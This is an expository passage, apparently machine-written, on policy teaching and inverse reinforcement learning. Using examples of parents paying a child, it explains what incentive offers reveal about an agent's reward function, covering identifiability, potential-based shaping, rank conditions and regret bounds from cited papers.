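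The principal may regret stopping so early if it later wants the agent to do something else. If the parents decided to send the child to a music lesson instead, they would still know that a payment of 6 beats the park, but they would have learned nothing about how much the child dislikes the piano.

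## What incentives can never reveal about the reward

Parents who stop at the first offer their child accepts learn little about the child's reward function. If they kept making offers, with no limit on money or time, they could measure things that passive observation never shows, but parts of the reward function would stay hidden whatever they offered.

### What a switching point shows

In the example with two places, the child goes home once the payment there exceeds x, the extra value of a step at the park over a step at home. The parents can therefore find x by varying the payment. If they know at the start that x is between 0 and 8 and always offer the midpoint of the remaining range, they know x to within 0.01 after ten offers.

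The result is in units of payment, such as minutes of television, and does not measure feeling. If one child enjoys the park, home and television all twice as much as another child does, both children switch at the same offer.

Amin and Singh show how much an experimenter can learn without paying the agent if it can choose any transition probabilities. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states. For every other state, it then lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state lies 70% of the way from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. However, these experiments can't reveal the scale of the reward. Amin and Singh call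 ambiguity "experimental" if a better experiment could remove it and "representational" if none could. They count scale as representational, but it is experimental for a principal that pays.

### What no offer shows

An offer Δ adds d_π·Δ to the value of a policy π, where d_π is the vector of discounted visits to each state. The principal can calculate this amount, so when the agent compares policies π and π′, the only unknown is the difference between their values under the agent's own reward, (d_π − d_π′)·R. The agent's responses can depend on R only through these differences.

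Two agents whose reward functions R and R′ agree on all these differences, from every starting state, respond alike to every offer. If the reward functions disagree on any of them, some offer separates the agents. One such offer is Δ = −(R + R′)/2. The first agent then plans for half of R − R′ and the second for half of R′ − R, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. (Adding the same amount in every state removes any negative payments.)

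Incentives can never reveal a constant added to every state's reward. Whether anything else stays hidden depends on the transitions. The child at the park, whose only way out is the road home, has four unknown rewards (park, road, home and evening) but only one choice. Even unlimited offers can therefore reveal only one number, the left side of the child's inequality.

The road has a weight of 1 in that number and home has a weight of 0.7, so a second child whose reward is 1 higher for arriving home and 0.7 lower for the road would produce the same number. The parents can't tell the two children apart, because anyone who walks this road arrives home one step later.

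Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose actions at random, with better actions more likely according to a known formula. A single policy of such an agent reveals how much better one action is than another in every state. It therefore leaves unknown exactly the same facts about the reward as unlimited incentive offers to an agent that always takes the best action.

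For an environment without chance, their condition is simple. Two states are linked if there is some state from which the agent can choose to go to either in one step. Incentives can reveal the state rewards up to a single constant if and only if these links connect all the states. In the example, a link joins the park and the road, but none reaches home or the evening. On the four-by-four grid, the child can always stay put or step to a neighbouring square, so the links connect every square. With enough offers, the parents could learn all 16 rewards up to a single constant.

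### Potential-based shaping

More stays hidden if the reward depends on the action as well as the state. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for taking action a in state s:

γ Σ P(s, a, s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this change, potential-based shaping, in 1999. It adds the discounted potential Φ of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Along any path, each step's subtraction cancels the previous step's addition, leaving only −Φ(start). This term is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't affect the agent's choices.

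Suppose there are again two places and γ is 0.5, and consider two children, Ann and Ben.

| Reward for | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| staying at the park | 2 | 1.5 |
| setting off from the park | 2 | 1 |
| staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| setting off from home | 0 | 0.5 |

Ann cares only about where she is. Ben likes being at the park less than she does, but he dislikes leaving it and enjoys setting off for it. His rewards equal Ann's after shaping with a potential of 1 for the park and 0 for home. Both children stay at the park without an offer, and both go home once the parents pay more than 2 for each step they spend at home. They also respond the same way to every other offer, even if the parents pay for particular actions.

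With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, and n of them remain free. On the four-by-four grid with 5 actions, unlimited offers would determine 64 numbers and leave 16 free. Cao and colleagues proved that for any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, including continuous ones, where rewards in situations the agent never encounters also remain unknown. Researchers who want a single answer can add a normalisation, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does, but this only picks one of the reward functions that fit.

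This ambiguity doesn't hinder teaching in the same environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call ambiguity unproblematic when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The parents want an offer that works, and the same offers work for Ann and Ben at the same cost. The parents could even choose a new target policy without knowing which child they have.

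### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin et al.) studies a closely related problem. A machine acts for a human in a series of tasks, each with its own environment and known reward function R. The human wants the machine to maximise θ + R, where θ is the human's private, fixed reward function. If the task is to park a car, R rewards parking, while θ covers what the human never spelled out, such as not boxing in the neighbours. Mathematically, the human corresponds to the agent in policy teaching, θ to the agent's reward and R to the incentive. However, the principal in policy teaching uses the incentive to outweigh θ, whereas the machine's goal is to serve θ.

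If the machine can choose the tasks, it can quickly learn θ up to a constant. Amin and colleagues use a simple environment with a reference state that the human can't leave, and set that state's reward to 0. In every other state, the human can either stay or move to the reference state. The human stays in s if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and moves if it is negative, so a single demonstration shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s) in every state. The machine chooses R to halve the range of possible values for each state, then repeats. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations give each of them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

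The guarantee is weaker if the environment is fixed and the machine can choose only R, which is the usual position of the principal in policy teaching. Some directions may then be invisible, as with the road and home. In the others, accuracy depends on how much the human's choices affect which states the human visits. Amin and colleagues measure this by the "spread", a singular value that is small if the visits under different policies barely differ in some direction. With d unknown rewards, they prove that some sequence of about d² log(d/ε) tasks brings the error below

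ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread

where K is the number of policies in the comparison. The proof also lets the algorithm break ties in a convenient way.

With only the park and home, the formula limits the error to ε if one policy spends all its discounted time at the park and another spends all of it at home. If the second policy spends only a tenth of its discounted time at home, because the child keeps getting lost on the way, the limit is 10ε.

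Amin and colleagues also consider a machine that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates the best policy only if the proposed one falls short of it by more than ε. They count each demonstration as a surprise, and they bound the number of surprises even if an adversary picks the tasks.

Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains θ, and acts as if its centre were the true reward function. After a surprise, it cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, much as a refusal cuts the consistent set, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that contains θ. A small cube around θ survives every cut, which limits the number of surprises to

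2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

With 16 states, one of them the reference state, d is 15. For ε = 0.01, measured as an average loss per step, the limit is about 3,500 surprises. It is this high mainly because the new ellipsoid includes much of the region that the cut removed. The proof guarantees only about a 3% reduction in volume per surprise, compared with 37% for a cut through the centroid. Using the centroid in the same proof would reduce the limit to 196, but the centroid is much harder to compute.

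In the worst case, every algorithm faces at least on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises. The adversary asks about one state at a time and sets R so that the machine has an even chance of being wrong. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for that state only. A machine that chooses its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations because each one gives information about every state.

A machine can also stop surprising the human without having learned θ. If every task is the same, it copies the first demonstration and never makes another mistake. The machine's estimate is guaranteed to be within ε of the truth only if no possible task could still surprise the human.

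These limits assume that the human shows how often the best policy visits each state. In a more realistic version, the human corrects a bad action by showing one run from the state where the machine took it, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach that state. Since a single run depends on luck, the machine collects a batch of corrections before it makes a cut, and the limit on surprises grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

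### When the environment changes

Hidden differences in reward start to matter when the transitions change. Suppose the parents have taught the child to take the road home, and then a gate opens from the park straight to the house. If the child values the park at 1, the road at −0.5 and home at 2, the parents need to promise more than 1.33 at home. If the child values home 1 more and the road 0.7 less, 0.33 is enough. The parents could not have learned which promise they would need from any incentive they offered before the gate opened.

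Ann and Ben also respond differently to the same payment if leaving the park becomes unreliable. Suppose the gate sticks, so that each attempt to leave succeeds only half the time. Ann still goes home for any payment above 2. Ben dislikes setting off from the park and now has to do it twice on average, so he needs more than 2.5. A payment of 2.2, which used to bring both children home, now works only for Ann.

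The problem is worse if the reward can also depend on where an action leads. While the gate worked, no attempt to leave failed, so the parents could not learn how either child feels about failing. Skalse and colleagues proved that a learned reward function of this kind can be wrong by any amount for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, even if it fits the old behaviour perfectly.

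In a game, one player's new strategy changes the other player's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds, such as rangers who plan patrols and poachers who react to them. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward in order to choose a better strategy. In some games, a leader who observes responses to only one fixed strategy, whichever it is, is left with a loss that no amount of data removes. A leader who chooses strategies for what they reveal can make the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can make it shrink faster in every game. These results are for games with a single move per round, and the paper describes the extension to many steps as an open problem.

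### The rank condition

Observing the agent in a second environment can also reveal things about the reward that the first did not. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are enough. Its experts choose at random in the same way as those of Cao and colleagues, but the test also applies to a principal that can make any offer in both environments.

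A difference between two reward functions stays hidden only if it is a shaping term in both environments at once. There must then be potentials Φ₁ for the first environment and Φ₂ for the second that satisfy, for every action a,

(I − γ₁P_a)Φ₁ = (I − γ₂P′_a)Φ₂

where P_a and P′_a are the transition matrices of the two environments. To count the solutions, Rolland and colleagues put the matrices I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P′_a side by side and stack the results for all the actions. The rank of this large matrix is the number of its columns that are independent of one another. It has 2|S| columns, and constant potentials always solve the equations, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. The principal can learn the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank equals 2|S| − 1.

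For Ann and Ben, the gate works in the first environment and sticks half the time in the second. With γ = 0.5 in both, the matrix is as follows.

| Action | Φ₁(park) | Φ₁(home) | Φ₂(park) | Φ₂(home) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the park | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave the park | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave home | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The rows for staying force the two potentials to be equal in each place. The row for leaving the park then forces the park and home to have the same potential, so both potentials must be the same constant everywhere. The rank is therefore 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the parents can find out everything about the reward except a constant. If the gate worked equally well in both environments, the two halves of the matrix would be identical and the rank would be 2.

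Changing the children's patience can have the same effect as changing the gate. If the gate works but the children's discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8, Ann still needs 2, while Ben needs only about 1.63, because the unpleasant moment of leaving now counts for less relative to the many steps at home.

The rank shows whether identification is possible, but not how hard it is. If the gate sticks only once in a hundred attempts, the rank is still 3, but Ben needs 2.005 and Ann 2, so the parents can tell the children apart only with offers between those two values. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also raise the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated probabilities, which measures how far the matrix is from having a lower rank.

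In 100 trials with random transitions, 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible. But no number of environments is enough if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions. A child may be much happier in sunshine but can't change the weather, so this preference never affects the child's choices. Economic models often contain such variables. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, where productivity fluctuates on its own, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. The reward became identifiable once Rolland and colleagues assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and the cost of investment.

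A principal may not need to identify the reward if it only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment. Every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour in the old environments gives an optimal policy in the new one if and only if observing the agent there would rule out none of these functions. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind, which moved the agent an extra step in a random direction. The reward was not identifiable, but the reward function they recovered from observing experts under four wind distributions produced the right policy under a new one.

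### Changing transitions in order to teach

A principal that can alter the environment can also teach by doing so. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) compares this to fitting training wheels to a child's bicycle, where a demonstration or a promise of sweets would not help much. The teacher leaves the rewards unchanged and makes small changes to the transition probabilities. It incurs a penalty that grows with the size of these changes and with the learner's distance from the target policy.

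Rabinovich and colleagues give an example where payments attached to states can't work. On a two-by-two grid, the learner should go from the lower left square to the upper left, then to the upper right, then to the lower right, and stay there. The learner can stay put anywhere, so it will follow this route only if the value of its position rises with every step. But that makes the last square the most valuable, and since it is next to the first, the learner will go there directly. They did induce the longer route by changing the transitions.

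### The agent's own welfare

The hidden part of the reward also matters if the principal cares how the agent fares. A child who is content everywhere and a child who is miserable everywhere can have reward functions that differ only by a constant. The two then respond identically to every offer in every environment, so parents who want to help the unhappier child can't tell from behaviour which one it is.

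Shaping hides more than the overall level. Without any payment, starting at the park instead of at home is worth 2 to Ann (4 versus 2) but only 1 to Ben (3 versus 2). If the parents could choose where the child starts, they could not tell from the child's responses to their offers how much that choice matters to the child.

They can still measure how much an offer helps. Once they know that x = 5, they know that a child who accepts a payment of 5.425 gains 0.425 in discounted total, compared with staying at the park unpaid. As long as payments are never negative, no offer can make the child worse off by its own standard, because it can always keep behaving as before. Both conclusions assume that payments simply add to the child's reward.

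### Unpaid states and small budgets

The principal learns less if it can pay in only some of the states. Suppose a child can go from school to the park, an arcade or home, and then stays there. The parents can pay only for being at home. Per step, the park is worth 5 more to the child than home, and the arcade is worth 3 more. The child switches from the park to home once the payment per step exceeds 5. The parents learn how much more the child values the park than home, but they learn only that the arcade is worth no more than the park.

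The parents don't need to know more while the available options stay the same, because two children who respond alike to every permitted offer are equally easy to teach. But if the park closes, the payment needed to keep the child out of the arcade could be anything up to 5. If the parents had also been able to pay the child for going to the arcade, they could have seen the child switch from the park to the arcade at a payment of 2, and worked out that the arcade was worth 3.

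Paying in the wrong states may reveal nothing about the reward. If the parents can pay only for being at school, where the child starts the walk and never returns, every policy earns the same payment. If they can pay only for being at the park, and aren't allowed to charge for it, a higher payment only strengthens the child's existing preference for the park.

A small budget also limits what the parents can learn about the reward. In the example with two places, parents with a budget of 6 can never narrow the 6-to-8 range. This doesn't affect what they can achieve with 6, but if they later have 7.5 to spend, they won't know whether that is enough.

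The budget restricts some questions more than others because it counts only the payments a child would collect by following the target policy. If the target is to go straight home from school, a payment at the arcade doesn't count towards the budget. The parents can therefore measure how the arcade compares with the park without using any of the budget, although they still have to pay for as long as the child stays at the arcade.

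## Versions that limit the total cost of learning

The original scheme counts how many offers the principal makes and ignores the losses from them. But a refused offer leaves the principal with behaviour it didn't want, and an accepted one may be far more generous than necessary. If the principal deals with the same agent for years, these losses may matter more than how soon it first succeeds. Several groups have therefore studied regret, the total of these losses, instead of the number of rounds. Most of them simplify the agent's problem to a single state, so the agent makes one choice per round and that choice doesn't affect later rounds.

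### One state and several actions

Suppose a child can spend each afternoon at the park, the arcade, a friend's house, the library or home, and the parents can promise a payment for each. The child picks the action with the highest R(a) + Δ(a). If it picks action i, the parents learn that

R(i) − R(a) ≥ Δ(a) − Δ(i) for every other action a

These are the IRL constraints for a single state. They involve only differences between rewards, so with n actions there are n − 1 numbers to learn.

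Suppose all the rewards are within 2 of each other. On a day without payments, the child goes to the park. The parents then offer a payment for going home and nothing for anything else. The child likes the other three places no better than the park, so the choice is between park and home, and it shows whether the payment exceeds the difference in reward between them. If that difference is 1.2, bisection gives offers of 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. Eight offers narrow the range from 2 to 2/256, or about 0.008. Finding all four differences to a precision of 0.01 therefore takes 32 rounds.

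This is harder if the available actions change from day to day, because the parents may not know the child's current favourite. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) solves this with large payments. If a payment of 2 is always enough to induce any action, the principal can offer 3 for one action and a little more than 3 for another. The agent will then choose one of these two, and its choice shows how it values one relative to the other. But each comparison costs the principal at least 3.

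### Refusals and overpayments

Suppose the parents value the child's going home 3 more than its going to the park. If they knew that the child values the park 1.2 more than home, they would pay just over 1.2 and gain almost 1.8 a day. Compared with that, a refusal loses them 1.8, while an accepted offer of 1.5 loses them only 0.3. In the eight rounds of bisection, the child refuses four offers, which costs the parents 7.2 in total, and accepts four, which costs them only 0.37 in overpayments.

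Starting from an offer that works and lowering it in small steps costs less. Kleinberg and Leighton developed this idea in 2003 for a seller looking for the highest price a buyer will accept. Suppose the parents know that the necessary payment lies in an interval of width w, where w is less than 1. They first offer the top of the interval, then lower the offer by w² a day until the child refuses. The child accepts at most about 1/w times, and the parents overpay by at most w each time, so the overpayments total at most about 1. The refusal costs a fixed amount, and afterwards the interval is w² wide.

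The width therefore shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, and falls below a millionth after five refusals. Total regret over T rounds grows like log log T, compared with log T for bisection.

This result depends on the kind of payment the principal can offer. *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal that can only share a fraction of its returns with the agent, so a single number sets the payments for all the actions. If every round is the same, regret can still grow as slowly as log log T. If the circumstances change, an adversary can introduce a third action that the agent usually prefers to an unfamiliar one, whatever fraction the principal offers. The agent's choice then doesn't reveal how the unfamiliar action compares with the remaining one. Even with three actions, each described by two numbers, regret grows at least as fast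 as T^(1/4). A principal that can pay for each action separately avoids this problem, because it can pay enough for any two actions that the agent won't choose the third.

### A principal that doesn't know its own returns

The parents in these examples know how much they gain when the child comes home. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, the agent knows its expected reward for each of n actions. The principal offers a payment for each action, sees which one the agent takes, and receives a random return whose average it doesn't know. The principal wants to maximise its returns minus its payments.

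There is no target policy, so the principal must learn its own returns to decide which action is worth paying for. It sees the return from an action only when the agent takes it. Suppose an afternoon at the library is worth 3.2 more to the parents than one at the park, but the child needs a payment of 1.7 to go there. The parents would gain 1.5, less than the 1.8 they gain if the child comes home. They have to pay for several library visits to find this out because the benefit varies from day to day.

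The least the principal can pay to induce an action is the reward the agent gives up by leaving its favourite action. The best action to induce is therefore the one with the highest combined reward for the principal and the agent.

### Estimating the agent's rewards from its choices

Dogan and colleagues fix the reward of one action at zero and use a linear program to find rewards that satisfy the inequalities from all past choices. These rewards are a point in the consistent set for a single state. The researchers accept any point in that set rather than looking for the centroid or another special point, so they need to show that the whole set becomes small.

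These versions use random offers to learn the agent's rewards. If an estimate is wrong by more than β for some action, each random offer has a probability of at least αβ² of leading the agent to make a choice that rules the estimate out, where α is a positive constant. After k random offers, every remaining estimate is probably within about √(log k/(αk)) of the truth.

The constant α can be tiny. The proof relies on offers in which the payments for n − 2 of the actions all fall in a low band that covers less than half of the permitted range. Each additional action more than halves the probability of this, so the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of actions. Scheid and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing which two actions to compare instead of relying on chance.

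### Balancing exploration and exploitation

The algorithm first offers the maximum payment for each action once, which gives the principal an initial observation of each action's return. In each later round t, it does one of two things.

- With probability m/t, or always if t is at most m, it explores by drawing all the payments at random.
- Otherwise it exploits what it has learned. It takes an estimate of the agent's rewards, calculates the payment that each action would require, and subtracts this from the average return it has seen from that action. It then offers a payment for the best action and nothing for the others.

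The payment includes an extra 2β, where β is the likely error in the estimated rewards. The required payment is a difference between two rewards, so it can be wrong by twice that error. With the extra amount, the agent is unlikely to refuse.

Dogan and colleagues state that regret is at most a constant times √(T log T), but the algorithm as printed makes too few random offers to achieve that bound. By round t it has made only about m ln t of them, and the extra payment depends on that number. With m = 19 and four actions, the principal makes about 100 random offers in the first 2,100 rounds and about 220 in the first million. Between round 2,100 and round one million, the extra payment falls by only a quarter, but the stated bound would require it to fall by a factor of about 16. The principal pays the extra amount in almost every round, so its total overpayment grows nearly in proportion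 to T.

More exploration would help. With about T^(2/3) random offers, the extra payment would shrink to about T^(−1/3), and exploration and overpayment would each cost about T^(2/3) in total, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Scheid and colleagues do better by separating the two learning problems. Their principal first spends about log₂ T rounds of bisection on each action to find the payment it requires. For four actions and 2,100 rounds, this takes 48 rounds. The principal adds 1/T to each estimate to avoid ties, so it overpays by at most 2/T a round, or 2 in total. It then chooses actions using any standard bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several options with random returns. With a common choice of algorithm, regret is at most a constant multiple of √(nT log T), plus a smaller term for the search.

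No method can do much better, because even a principal that knew every required payment would still face the bandit problem. The regret therefore grows like √T because the principal doesn't know its own returns. If it did, only the regret from the search would remain, which grows like log T. In a simulation with five actions, the regret of this method was almost as low as that of a principal that knew the agent's rewards from the start. The algorithm of Dogan and colleagues did considerably worse.

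### Simulated patients

Dogan and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated healthcare provider that pays patients to take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Every week from age 40 to age 80 (2,100 weeks), each patient chooses to take about 5%, 25%, 60% or 90% of the prescribed doses. The provider's costs come from data on patients' medical spending.

A patient who takes a share δ of the doses gets a weekly reward, in dollars, of

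bδ − 4.07δ²

where b is the benefit the patient perceives and the second term covers side effects, expense and effort. The average b is about 2.08, and its standard deviation is about 12.98. A patient with the average b would choose the 25% level and would need about $1.69 a week to move to 90%. A patient whose b is one standard deviation lower would barely take the drug and would need about $12.55. The provider may therefore not want every patient to reach the highest level.

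The simulation used ten patients and repeated the whole sequence ten times. In most weeks the patients chose the level the provider was aiming for, and over time that level was more often the one that was truly best for the provider. Extending the initial period of random offers from 13 to 19 weeks reduced regret by about 71%, but extending it to 26 weeks made the results worse.

The estimated rewards also approached the true ones at roughly the predicted rate, but only after Dogan and colleagues had rescaled the theoretical error to fit. The algorithm made the task harder than necessary by estimating the reward for each level separately, even though the simulated patients differ only in b. A provider that knew the formula could have searched for one number instead of three.

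### Actions that vary continuously

A child who decides how long to practise the piano can practise slightly longer for a slightly higher payment. Two 2026 papers from KTH in Stockholm, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* and *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, study this kind of response.

In the simplest version, an agent chooses a number x from an interval and has a private cost ℓ(x). The principal sets a payment w per unit of x. The agent increases x until the cost of a little more equals the payment for it:

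ℓ′(x) = w

The principal assumes that the agent's marginal cost, ℓ′(x), is a polynomial with unknown coefficients, so each response gives one linear equation in those coefficients.

Suppose the child can practise for up to two hours and has a marginal cost of 2x − 1 after x hours. The parents know only that the marginal cost has the form a + bx. Without payment, the child practises for half an hour, so a + 0.5b = 0. At a payment of 1 an hour, it practises for an hour, so a + b = 1. The parents can work out from these equations that a = −1 and b = 2. To get an hour and a half of practice, they should pay 2 an hour.

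The equation holds only if the child stops between the two limits. At 5 an hour the child practises for the full two hours, and the parents learn only that its marginal cost at that point is at most 5. The payments that lead to a response between the limits form what the papers call the informative region, which here runs from −1 (a charge for practising) to 3. The principal doesn't know the region in advance, but it can see when a response lies at a limit and leave it out of the estimate.

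### Switching between probing and exploiting

With noisy data, two responses are no longer enough, so the principal fits the coefficients by least squares. In the basic model, the noise affects only the record of the payments, as might happen if a separate statistical office does the estimation. The principal must also vary the payments. If it always offered the payment it currently believed to be right, it would see much the same response every time and couldn't tell the coefficients apart.

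The algorithm measures how well past responses determine the least certain combination of coefficients. If this measure is below about t^γ log t in round t, the principal offers a random payment and updates its estimate of the coefficients. Otherwise, it offers the payment that should produce the desired action according to the current estimate.

A higher γ means more probing and more accurate estimates. The number of probing rounds grows like t^γ log t, and the squared error of the coefficients shrinks like t^(−γ). In the earlier paper, regret is the sum of the squared distances between the agent's action and the desired one, and it grows no faster than t^γ log t for any 2/3 ≤ γ < 1. The later paper allows γ = 1/2, which reduces the bound to √t log t. Both bounds hold with probability one, but only in the long run. In the simulations, regret per round stayed almost constant for a long time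 if the random payments varied too little.

Squaring shrinks small errors, so a miss of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. If the principal cares about the plain distance instead, the misses in the exploiting rounds add up to about t^(1 − γ/2). This is about t^(3/4) when γ = 1/2. When γ = 2/3, both kinds of loss are about t^(2/3).

The earlier paper also leaves the payments out of regret. The later one includes them in the principal's cost and lets the principal choose the total payment at the desired action. For example, the parents could pay 2 for every hour above an hour and a half and charge 2 for every hour below it. The child would practise for an hour and a half and receive nothing. But the rules for admissible incentives forbid punishing too little practice, and the scheme assumes that the child can't opt out.

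The later paper also covers several agents whose costs depend on each other's actions, such as drivers on the same roads. Each response then gives one equation per agent, if the agents reach an equilibrium where none of them can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. One simulation has three agents with ten unknown coefficients each, so without noise, ten sufficiently varied responses would determine all 30.

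Noise in the agents' behaviour is a harder problem. A child who is tired one day both practises less and has a higher marginal cost, so ordinary least squares gives a biased answer even with unlimited data. The remedy is to make each probing offer three times. The estimator combines the first two responses, whose random disturbances are independent, and uses the third to check that the responses lie safely inside the limits. The growth rates stay the same if the disturbances are bounded and the range of actions is wide enough.

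### Smooth responses and discrete choices

An agent that chooses among separate actions reveals only which one it prefers at the current payments. To measure how much it prefers that action, the principal has to search for the payment at which the agent switches. An agent with a continuous action is already indifferent between doing slightly more and slightly less, so every response inside the limits gives an equation instead of an inequality, just as the indifferent child with x = 3.1 revealed its exact preference in a single round.

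However, the equation is more sensitive to small mistakes. At a payment of 1 an hour, a child who practises for 1.1 hours instead of 1 loses only 0.01, but the parents would conclude that the child's marginal cost at 1.1 hours is 1 when it is really 1.2. In a choice between the park and home, a mistake that loses the child 0.01 puts the parents' estimate off by at most 0.01.

The principal also needs the right formula for the marginal cost. In another simulation, the true costs involved sines and cosines, but the principal fitted polynomials. Its payments came close to the right ones and then stopped improving. The estimator of Dogan and colleagues avoids this error because it assumes no formula, but it can't use what it learns about one action to infer anything about an action it has never compared with the others.

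### Extending the results to sequential decisions

Bisection extends to sequential decisions if the principal can pay for actions in particular states. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, replaces the difference in rewards with the difference in Q values. To induce action a in state s, the principal needs to pay slightly more than

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over all actions a′. Payments in later states could in principle change these Q values. But a payment that only just makes up the difference leaves the agent no better off than before, so the value of each state stays the same. If the principal overpays by different amounts in different states, the values do change, and the errors can add up over many steps.

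The rule about combined rewards also applies here, so the principal does best by inducing the policy with the highest combined reward. This is because subtracting the required payment from the principal's return has the same effect as adding the agent's own reward after potential-based shaping, with each state's value as its potential.

Helou's mechanism first estimates the payments by bisection over batches of episodes, then uses a standard learning algorithm to choose which actions to induce. The loss in combined reward per episode shrinks to zero, even if the agent is still learning, as long as the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But payments cancel out of the combined reward, so this result doesn't limit what the principal spends. The result also requires the agent to visit every state often, because the principal sees the agent's actions but not its whole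 policy. Helou's simulation tests only a fixed subsidy, not the search for the right payments.

The linear version of Scheid and colleagues' method can also be extended to policies, though this extension is a short derivation and not a published theorem. Their agent chooses among vectors, and its reward is an unknown weighted sum of the chosen vector's entries. A policy can be represented as a vector that lists its discounted visits to each state. With d states and T rounds, regret would then be at most about d√T log T. However, the principal would have to pay for whole policies, and the bound allows up to 192 d log(dT) rounds of search. With 20 states, that limit exceeds T until T reaches about 53,000.

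Dogan and colleagues' estimator has a natural counterpart in the IRL constraints, but their regret analysis doesn't extend usefully. It would treat each policy as a separate action, and its guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of actions.

The KTH results apply to agents whose choices don't affect later rounds. In a Markov decision process with finitely many actions, an optimal agent also switches abruptly between policies as the payments change, so the principal has no equation to use. But if the agent chooses at random as Cao and colleagues assume, the frequency of each action changes gradually with the payments.

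## Agents that make mistakes, are still learning or plan ahead

While searching for an offer, the principal treats every response as proof of what the agent values. This is sound only if the agent plans perfectly, already knows what it values and does not try to influence later offers.

### What one mistake does

The child with x = 5 values a step at the park 5 more than a step at home. The parents offer 3.1 and then 4.65, and the child stays at the park both times. The third offer, 5.425, is high enough, but suppose the child stays anyway, out of habit. The parents conclude that x is at least 5.425. This excludes the true value from the consistent set, and no later response can bring it back, because the parents only add constraints.

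In this case the mistake costs the parents only about 0.39, because they offer 5.8125 next and the child accepts. A mistake does more damage if the parents try to save time by offering their whole budget of 6 right away. If the child absent-mindedly stays at the park, they conclude that x is at least 6, find no candidate left and report FAILURE, although any payment above 5 would normally have worked. They cannot detect the error, because every x from 6 to 8 still fits what they saw.

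The child may also go home by mistake. Suppose it does so at the first offer of 3.1 and is back at the park the next day. If the parents resume the search and treat both responses as proof, they must conclude that x is exactly 3.1. When the child then refuses 3.3, no value of x fits its responses, so the parents know that something is wrong.

Each response covers a whole policy, so the agent has many chances to make a mistake. If the child on the four-by-four grid picks a worse action on each square 1% of the time, about 15% of its responses contain a mistake. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one mistake is about 80%, and a single mistake rules out the true reward function.

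The simplest way to handle mistakes is to repeat each offer before drawing a conclusion. If the child errs one time in ten and the errors are independent, the majority of three responses is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repeating offers this way triples the number of rounds, though, and it doesn't help with errors the child makes every time, such as misjudging the walk home.

### Replacing cuts with probabilities

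A probabilistic choice model lets the principal learn from a response without ruling anything out completely. In the most common one, the Boltzmann model, the agent picks better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value). The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. For a child who decides between staying at the park and going home for a payment p, the model gives

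odds of going home = exp(β(p − x))

The table shows the chance that two children go home if β = 5.

| Payment at home | Child with x = 5 | Child with x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.65 | 15% | less than 0.01% |
| 5.2 | 73% | 0.01% |
| 5.425 | 89% | 0.04% |
| 5.8125 | 98% | 0.3% |

Suppose the parents think x is equally likely to be 5 or 7. If the child refuses 5.425, 7 becomes about nine times as likely as 5, whereas a hard cut would have eliminated 5. If the child then accepts 5.8125, 5 becomes about 40 times as likely as 7. The parents recover from the misleading refusal because they never reduced the probability of the true value, 5, to zero.

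Under this model, success is also a matter of probability. A payment of 5.2 met the strictness margin for the child with x = 5, but here it brings the child home only 73% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the parents need to pay about 5.59. They also can't stop at the first acceptance, which may have been luck. Zhang and Parkes left for future work a Bayesian version of their method that would track such probabilities.

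The principal has to choose β. If β is too high, one mistake by the agent has almost the same effect as it would under a hard cut. If β is too low, the principal learns very little from each response.

### When the choice model is wrong

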